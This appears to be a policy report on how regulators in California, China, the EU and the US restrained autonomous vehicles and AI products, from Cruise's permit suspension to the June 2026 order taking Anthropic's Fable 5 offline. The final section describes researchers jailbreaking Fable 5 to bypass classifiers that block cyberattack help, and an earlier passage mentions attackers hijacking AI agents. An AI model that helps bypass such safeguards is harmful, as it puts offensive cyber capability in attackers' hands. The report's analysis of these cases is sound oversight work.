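California issues separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing with nobody in the car, and deployment, meaning service to the public. A company that carries passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

Under the rules in force in 2023, the DMV could suspend a deployment permit without first going to court if it determined from the cars' performance that they were not safe for the public. The company had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV had to hold within 21 days, but the suspension stayed in force while the company argued its case.

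Arizona, where the first death occurred, had chosen to impose very few restrictions on testing.

### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that the employee behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a video on a mobile device.

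The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone, published its findings 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was in control, and had designed that system not to brake hard if doing so could lessen a crash but not prevent it. That left the braking to the operator, who looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

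The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight also contributed. Uber's testing unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators using phones against its rules, so it had good reason to know that people stop paying attention when a car drives itself.

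Uber stopped its road tests in every city the day after the crash. Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's testing a week later, on 26 March, when Uber's tests there had already stopped. The order mainly prevented Uber from restarting in Arizona without the state's consent, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for managing inattentive operators, and that the state have experts review each application.

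Uber returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph. It put two employees in each car again, installed a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds, and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software and told the NTSB that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided Herzberg. Because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, the result is weak evidence about how the car would have handled unfamiliar situations.

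The crash and the investigation seem to have changed more than Arizona's suspension did. Pennsylvania had no guidance on testing automated vehicles when Uber first used Pittsburgh's streets. It published some in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require safety assessments from developers and to evaluate those assessments. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

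In December 2020 Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The suspension is unlikely to have been the main reason for the sale, because it covered only one state and came more than two and a half years earlier.

### Cruise's collision and the DMV's order

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a paid driverless service in San Francisco around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit. It didn't want to do either, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

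At about 9.30 pm on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

DMV officials met Cruise the next day to discuss the collision. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise told them it had moved again. They learned this from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two grounds.

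The first was safety. The DMV reasoned that a car that pulls over with someone under it "may lack the ability" to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that this was an "extremely rare event". That was true of the hit-and-run, but the car pulled over on its own, and doing so could have been equally dangerous after any collision that left a person under it.

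The second ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote that the omission made it harder to evaluate Cruise's cars properly and in time, and so put the public at risk. This ground was partly precautionary, though it looks like a punishment. The DMV depends on companies to report what went wrong because it cannot monitor every car itself. Once it had learned about the dragging from somebody else, it had reason to doubt what Cruise had told it about other incidents, and a software update could not remove that doubt.

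Cruise said at the time that it had shown the DMV the whole video. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and chose to rely on the video instead of mentioning it. The poor connection weakens the charge of deliberate deception, but it doesn't explain why the staff didn't mention the dragging, which was the most serious thing the car had done.

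The timing of the order is harder to justify. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites a rule that requires immediate suspension when needed for public safety. Yet Cruise's cars kept driving for 22 days after the collision, the last 11 of them after the DMV had the full video. The department may have needed that time to check the facts. But if it believed the cars were an urgent danger, it could have suspended the permit first and lifted the suspension later.

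The DMV set no time limit on Cruise's suspension. Cruise could return once it had shown that it had corrected the problems behind the suspension. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps and said it would not approve reinstatement until Cruise had completed them "to the department's satisfaction".

### What the DMV ordered and what Cruise and General Motors decided

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but not its permit to test with a safety driver. The DMV had no authority outside California. Cruise or its owner decided most of what happened to the company afterwards.

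| Date | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | Driverless service and driverless testing stopped in California | DMV |
| 24 October 2023 | Cruise lost permission to carry the public in its driverless cars in California | CPUC |
| 26 October 2023 | Driverless service stopped in every other state | Cruise |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned | Cruise and Vogt |
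| December 2023 | Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff | Cruise |
| April to September 2024 | Cars with people at the wheel returned to Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, and then to two cities in Silicon Valley | Cruise |
| December 2024 | Funding for robotaxis ended | General Motors |

Cruise also paid three penalties in 2024: $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, to whom it admitted submitting a false report. All three were for what Cruise had told officials, rather than for the collision itself. The penalties totalled about $2.1 million, very little for a company that had been costing General Motors well over a billion dollars a year, and they hurt Cruise far less than losing its licence to operate in its main market.

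General Motors announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business (the California State Assembly dates this two months too early). GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and it kept Cruise's technology for the driver assistance system in its own cars. The suspension probably contributed to both reasons, because Cruise earned nothing from passengers for more than a year while Waymo took the market. But no regulator had closed Cruise, which was already testing again with safety drivers, and an owner willing to keep funding it could have applied for reinstatement.

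The suspension stopped the hazard it was aimed at, since no Cruise car drove in California without somebody at the wheel after October 2023. It also led Cruise to correct the software in its whole fleet. The DMV never had to decide how much evidence was enough to let the cars return, so the case is little help in judging whether its conditions for reinstatement were workable.

Some critics thought the DMV had acted far too late. In a press release quoted by KQED, Peter Finn of the Teamsters said regulators should make sure such systems are safe before companies offer them to the public. The union represents drivers and wanted to keep people in heavy vehicles. Finn's position is the strong form of the precautionary principle, and California later moved partway towards it.

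### How Waymo fared

The DMV's order applied only to Cruise, so Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept driving on the same streets. In February 2024 the CPUC suspended Waymo's expansion plans until June after several San Francisco agencies protested, but it approved them in March, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. By September 2025 Waymo was carrying 1.37 million passengers a month in California. Two months later the DMV allowed it to operate across the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported.

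People who wanted a driverless taxi could substitute another supplier's for Cruise's. This didn't defeat the purpose of the suspension, because the DMV objected to Cruise's cars and reporting and had no such complaint about Waymo's.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury. The company's own figures are averages over the places where it has chosen to drive, and it offered no freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Averages can also hide a specific danger, such as unsafe behavior around road workers.

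The figures are also much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause less than one death over that distance. A robotaxi fleet somewhat more deadly than human drivers could easily have driven that far without a fatal crash.

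Raw counts are even less useful, because they include crashes that other drivers caused and don't account for the distance driven. Self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the year before June 2026. Since 2021 they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, 183 of them minor, and two deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year while the rate per million miles fell. If the cars drove four times as far, for example, three times as many crashes would mean a rate a quarter lower.

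Crash figures also leave out other problems that robotaxis cause. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and waited 53 minutes on one call. The DMV did not suspend Waymo's permit.

### Pony.ai and California's 2026 rules

Before 2026 the DMV had acted against only one other company. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV withdrew the company's permission to test without a driver. NHTSA traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that had made the software shut down, and accepted that Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately. The company got permission to test again, with safety drivers, only in late 2022, after a further dispute with the DMV over the drivers it employed.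 It has since moved its operations out of California.

Pony.ai corrected the known fault immediately, but about a year later it still could not test without a safety driver. Cruise and Waymo, by contrast, caused months of disruption in San Francisco without losing a permit. This difference is roughly what one would expect when a regulator's mildest sanction is to stop a company completely, because that sanction is easier to use against a small tester than against a service with many customers.

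The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that give it several options in between. It can now limit a company's fleet size, hours, speed or area, forbid it to drive in certain weather, or require a person in the car. The California State Assembly noted that these powers mirror the voluntary fleet cut that the DMV had negotiated with Cruise. The rules also changed what companies must show and report, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the Assembly's paper:

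- A company has to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.
- An ordinary car has to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and the same again without one, before the company can apply to serve the public.
- Companies must report crashes to the DMV under every type of permit. The old rules required this only for test vehicles, though companies had also sent in reports of other crashes.
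- They must report every time a car gets stuck in traffic and needs a person to move it. The DMV had previously learned of such cases from the news and social media.

The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Since July, police have been able to issue notices to a company for traffic violations, but the notices carry no set penalty.

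Cruise's suspension was one of several causes of these changes. A 2024 state law, passed after complaints from San Francisco's emergency services, required some of the changes. The DMV published its first draft of the rules ten months after the suspension and finished them 20 months later. The rules tightened some precautions but relaxed another by allowing driverless heavy trucks on California's roads for the first time.

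### The freeway restriction on Waymo

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. At the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, one of the company's engineering directors, warned that collisions are more severe at higher speeds and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Construction and police activity both later caused problems.

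In April and May 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. The company voluntarily stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June to correct the software, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

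On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo still serves passengers on other streets. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. The restriction was still in force on 18 November.

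This is the most clearly precautionary of the American cases, because Waymo said nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit in the construction zone incidents. The DMV also had good evidence that another incident was likely, since the problem had come back after Waymo paused, changed its software and declared itself ready.

The narrower power made the restriction easier to justify. If Waymo's figure for injuries is even roughly right, suspending its whole fleet would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented, because many passengers would have gone back to human drivers. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the specific danger to road workers and has a much smaller drawback, mostly longer journeys. Waymo had also told regulators about the earlier problems itself, but this can't fully explain why the DMV treated it more gently than Cruise, because the DMV had no power to impose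 a partial restriction in 2023.

### China's halt on new licences

China responded to a robotaxi failure by stopping the whole industry from expanding. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis belonging to the technology company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, according to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report published a hundred days later.

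China's national regulators stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles in April, according to Bloomberg's *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, published in The Straits Times. Companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter new cities, but Baidu's rivals could keep running their existing cars. Baidu had to stop its service in Wuhan while local officials investigated. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, The Standard).

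Freezing new licences is a precaution against a fault that other companies may share. It stops the number of cars that might have the fault from growing while officials look for the cause, without disrupting service for existing passengers. But companies with no part in the failure also have to wait. China had used the same measure in late 2024 for a different purpose, freezing approvals for several months to calm protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.

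Regulators finished reviewing the industry in late June and began issuing licences again in some cities in July, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets since early July, some with safety drivers, but ifeng reported on 9 July that most of the city's fleet was still parked under covers.

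Neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by then. ifeng blamed a lost connection to Baidu's remote servers, which triggered a safety routine that made each car stop where it was. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a self-driving car to handle a lost connection safely by itself. If ifeng is right, the standard would address the fault, but China let companies expand again before the standard was in force.

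## AI products delayed in the European Union

Companies don't need a permit to offer a chatbot in the European Union, so regulators there can't stop one by suspending its permit, as California did with Cruise. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has still delayed several AI projects, mostly by asking questions. Google postponed its Bard chatbot for about a month in 2023 after the DPC raised concerns, and Meta put off training on European users' posts for eleven months. Neither company was under an order to do so. X (formerly Twitter) resisted, and the DPC took it to court.

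Apple has also kept AI features off European iPhones. It blames a competition law, while the European Commission says the decision was Apple's alone.

### How a question delays a launch

The GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the planned use, the risks to people and what the company will do about those risks. The company usually doesn't need a regulator's approval to go ahead.

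A regulator that hears about a launch can ask for the assessment and send further questions. The company may still launch on the planned date, but poor answers give the regulator a reason to use its formal powers. These include orders like the one that took ChatGPT offline in Italy, and fines of up to 4% of global revenue. A delay of a few weeks is a small setback compared with that risk.

Google, Meta and X all have their main EU establishments in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority under the one-stop-shop rule. A company that postpones a launch to satisfy the DPC therefore usually postpones it everywhere in the EU.

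This approach is quick, and the regulator doesn't have to prove a violation. But it produces no decision that a court could review, and outsiders learn only what the regulator and the company choose to disclose.

### Google's Bard

Google planned to launch Bard in the EU in mid-June 2023. That week Graham Doyle, deputy commissioner of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), said the DPC had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment or any supporting documents. He said the DPC had urgently asked for them and sent more questions, and that Bard would "not now launch this week", according to Gizmodo.

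It is unclear how much notice Google had given the DPC. In June, according to Silicon Republic, Doyle said Google had "recently" told the DPC about the launch. In July, The Irish Times (2023) quoted him as saying that Google had announced its plans in May and that the DPC had sent detailed questions then. If so, Google had at least about two weeks to send an assessment. Doyle did not say whether Google had not written one or had written one but not handed it over.

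A letter from Britain's data protection regulator gives examples of such questions. On 15 June the ICO (2023) asked Google how it filtered personal data out of Bard's answers and how it ensured that the personal data used in training was accurate. It also asked how many complaints Google had received from people in Britain, and whether Google had assessed how likely children were to use the service. A careful developer should already have most of this information on file, so a regulator could take a long silence as a sign that the developer lacks it.

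Bard launched in the EU on 13 July. According to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023), users could now find out how Google used their data, opt out of some uses and control whether Google saved their conversations. Google also agreed to review the service and report to the DPC after three months.

The DPC said its questions had led to these changes. Google said at the launch that it had "proactively engaged" with privacy regulators, according to Fortune (2023), but this overstates its cooperation, since it had not sent the main document by the week of its planned launch. Google launched Bard in Brazil on the same day. Brazil's data protection law follows the GDPR closely, so Google may have been cautious about such laws even where no regulator had publicly objected.

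As with ChatGPT in Italy, the known changes affected what users could see and choose but did not alter the model. On 12 September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, the model behind Bard in 2023. Bard had by then been available in the EU for fourteen months. A month's delay was enough to improve a privacy notice and some settings, but it did not resolve whether the training was legal.

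### Meta's assistant and its training on European posts

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June. In early June noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed complaints in 11 countries and asked regulators to stop the plan. According to an Agence France-Presse report in SpaceDaily, noyb claimed that Meta intended to use public and non-public data going back to 2007. The DPC described a narrower plan that left out private posts.

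On 14 June Meta agreed to pause training. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) described this in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) as a "decision by Meta" that followed "intensive engagement". But Meta said it was disappointed by the DPC's request to delay training, according to Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (2024), and called the pause a step backwards for European innovation, according to Silicon Republic. British regulators had also asked for a pause, as the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) confirmed. Without these requests, the training would almost certainly have started in June.

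The delay to Meta's assistant is harder to attribute. The DPC's request concerned training, but Meta also put the assistant's European launch on hold. Hamburg's data protection authority reported in *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) that neither had a new date. Meta argued that an assistant without local data would be second-rate, but it launched one in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on European posts. It could presumably have done the same in 2024. The DPC therefore delayed the training, but Meta's own judgment about quality explains much of the delay to the assistant.

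The training pause lasted until 27 May 2025. Some of that time had little to do with Meta's plans. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how privacy law applies to AI models, because it wanted all the national authorities to take the same approach. The opinion came in December, and Meta then revised its proposal. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes that Meta made over the whole period:

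- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them longer to respond.
- It made the objection form easier to use, and made it work inside the apps and in every European country.
- It told users how to make all their old posts private, which kept those posts out of training.
- It removed identifying details from the data, and filtered both the data and the model's answers.
- It updated its risk assessments and its written case for relying on legitimate interest.

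Meta also had to send the DPC a report on how well the safeguards worked, due in October 2025.

Privacy groups did not get the change they most wanted, since Meta still trained on the posts of anyone who didn't object. But Meta's objection form was much more useful than the one OpenAI introduced in Italy after training its models, because users had months to object before Meta used their posts.

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, tried to stop the training in court. On 23 May 2025, four days before Meta planned to start, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction. After a summary review, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The court was judging Meta's revised plan and not the one from 2024, so the eleven-month pause may still have blocked something unlawful. But the ruling shows that informal pressure can restrain a company for longer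 than a court would have.

### X and the Irish High Court

X began using European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, on 7 May 2024. It gave users no way to object until weeks later, and most learned of the practice from another user's widely shared post in late July. The DPC asked X to stop processing the data or postpone the next version of Grok. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), the DPC told the court that X had refused both requests.

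The DPC then used Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act for the first time. Under that section, it can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection. The DPC asked for orders covering X's use of personal data to train any AI system. X denied breaking the law and called the orders "draconian", arguing that they would stop it from performing functions essential to running the platform in Europe.

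At the hearing on 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts from 7 May to 1 August, as the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The judge, Leonie Reynolds, had said she was satisfied that the matter was urgent. She said X seemed to accept that safeguards were necessary, but had not introduced them until months after it began using the data, and even then not for all users at once. On 4 September X made its undertaking permanent and the DPC dropped the case. X's lawyer told the court that the company had already deleted the data.

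This restriction was tougher than those Google or Meta faced, because X had to give up data it had already collected. It was still much narrower than what the DPC had asked for. X could still train on later posts, whose authors had been able to opt out, and the undertaking did not cover any model already trained on the earlier posts. In remarks that the Data Protection Commission (2024) published, the judge said she thought that model was Grok 1, but she was unsure. The case also did not delay the product, since xAI released Grok-2 five days after the hearing.

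The settlement also meant that no court decided whether the training was legal. noyb complained that the DPC had focused on safeguards and X's lack of cooperation instead of that question, according to Silicon UK's *Ireland Data Regulator Opens X Probe Over Grok AI Training*. noyb filed its own complaints in nine countries, arguing that X needed users' consent. The criticism was fair, and eight months later the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had used the posts lawfully and told users enough about it (Data Protection Commission, 2025). But a case about legality would probably have taken much longer than a month, and X could have kept training in the meantime.

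In November 2026 the DPC got X to stop training on data collected by an AI agent called Grok Bot, this time without going to court. In late October the agent had begun collecting information about people who did not use it, which could include holiday photos they sent to a friend who did. X confirmed that it had stopped the training after the DPC asked it to, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, which cites an interview that DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland gave to Politico.

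X may have agreed quickly partly because it learned in 2024 that the DPC was willing to go to court. The usual remedies, a notice and an objection form, would also have been difficult to apply. A company can show them to its own users, but a person in somebody else's photograph may not know that the agent exists. Sunderland said the DPC was talking to a second company, which he did not name, about similar plans.

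### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said it would not be available on iPhones or iPads in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with their own. Under the DMA, Apple has to give other companies' assistants the same access to the phone that Siri AI has.

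Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) argued that giving rival assistants the same access as Siri AI would be dangerous, because they could read and send messages, make purchases and control other apps. Researchers have already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants use the same features safely. It proposed to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but said the European Commission had rejected this and every other proposal.

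Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that nothing in the DMA prevented the company from launching new products, according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*. He said Apple had asked for an exemption from its duties instead of finding a way to meet them. Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026) reported him as saying that an exemption was not an option because other AI agents would not have "an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users".

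Both accounts describe the same request, for at least 18 months in which Siri AI would have had better access than its rivals. Apple considered the time necessary to protect users, while the Commission objected that it would give Siri AI a head start. Regnier overstates Apple's responsibility in claiming that the decision was Apple's alone, since Siri AI would probably have launched if the Commission had agreed to the 18 months. Apple also overstates the law's effect in claiming that it left the company unable to launch. Apple could have opened the iPhone to rivals from the first day, but chose not to because it thought the risk was too high.

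Siri AI is available in the EU on Macs and on Apple's Vision Pro headset. This supports Apple's claim that the DMA delayed it on the iPhone and iPad, because the interoperability duties at issue apply to those devices. The Commission was protecting competition, and the Mac and Vision Pro releases also show that European officials were not trying to keep Siri AI from Europeans as a danger. Only Apple argued for precaution, and it wanted to limit other companies' AI agents.

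Apple may have had another motive. Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks it is using the missing assistant to turn frustrated customers against the EU's rules, according to Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE*. That is one reporter's interpretation, and withholding a major feature is risky in a region that brings in about 27% of Apple's sales. But the theory is somewhat plausible, because Apple has called for the DMA's repeal and has delayed other features in the EU, including live translation on AirPods.

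Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the dispute on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). Apple released its new iPhone software on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU, and in early November it still had no launch date, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. Apple's first set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, reached Europe in March 2025, about five months late. Gurman expects a similar wait this time.

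Meta withheld a frontier model from European developers without any known request from a regulator. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, a family of models that developers could download and adapt. Its usage policy barred people living in the EU and companies based there from doing so, though Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. Meta gave no reason in the policy and mentioned no regulator, so the restriction appears to have been its own choice, perhaps because it anticipated legal trouble.

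### What the delays obtained

| Product or data | What the regulator did | Length of delay | Changes obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | Asked questions | About one month | Clearer information, opt-outs, control over saved conversations, a later report |
| Meta's training on European posts | Asked Meta to wait | Eleven months | Longer notice, a better objection form, filters, new risk assessments, a later report |
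| Meta's AI assistant | Made no separate request that is publicly known | About nine months | None beyond those for training |
| X's posts from May to July 2024 | Went to court | Permanent | Deletion of the posts |
| Grok Bot's data about other people | Asked X to stop | Open-ended, from November 2026 | None announced yet |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Refused an 18-month exemption | Open-ended, from September 2026 | None agreed by early November |

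Longer delays did not reliably bring more changes. Within a month, Google made changes that resemble the simpler items on Meta's list, while Apple and the Commission had agreed on nothing five months after Apple's announcement. Google could meet the DPC's concerns with new text and settings, a small concession. Apple would have had to give its competitors access to the most valuable parts of the iPhone.

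The DPC also achieved less than its list of Meta's improvements suggests. It compiled the list itself, and the GDPR already required several of the items, such as the risk assessments. Getting a company to obey the law before it launches a product is useful, especially when the alternative is a fine years later. But like Italy's order against ChatGPT, these delays were precautionary mainly in their timing.

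## The US order that took two frontier models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, a US order forced offline Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the most capable models that the American developer Anthropic had released. The Commerce Department sent the order as a letter three days after the models launched, and it took effect immediately. Unlike the European launch delays, it affected models that were already in use. This is the first known case of a government forcing a publicly released frontier model offline everywhere. Italy's earlier order against ChatGPT affected users only in Italy.

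### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had given an earlier version to only about 50 partners in April, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that might help a cyberattacker.

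A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable, bypassing some of its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Reporters could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable at the government's request (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

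Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. At 5.21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also covered people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some Anthropic staff.

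American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. A user's internet address gives a rough location but doesn't show citizenship. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's AI "czar", published the administration's account the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned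 Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said officials would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

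Semafor also reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The report is too thinly sourced to be strong evidence. But officials had worried before about who had access to Mythos. According to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, they had considered export controls when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access, and held off after Anthropic withdrew it.

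Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the bypass had exposed a few simple, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Before the launch, its own staff, outside firms and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

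Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the order denied foreign attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, at least for the flaws in Amazon's report.

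Anthropic ran those tests itself during a dispute about its own product. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, offers some outside support. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, which she regarded as ordinary defensive work. Anthropic gave her the report, which is a reason for some caution, but officials don't appear to have published any technical evidence against her reading.

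Anthropic's position shifted slightly. On 12 June its executives told officials that Amazon's finding did not show a flaw in Fable's safety systems. By 30 June the company was calling it a bypass, but one that reached only probably harmless requests that Fable blocks as a precaution. Amazon had therefore found a real gap, and the dispute was about how much it mattered.

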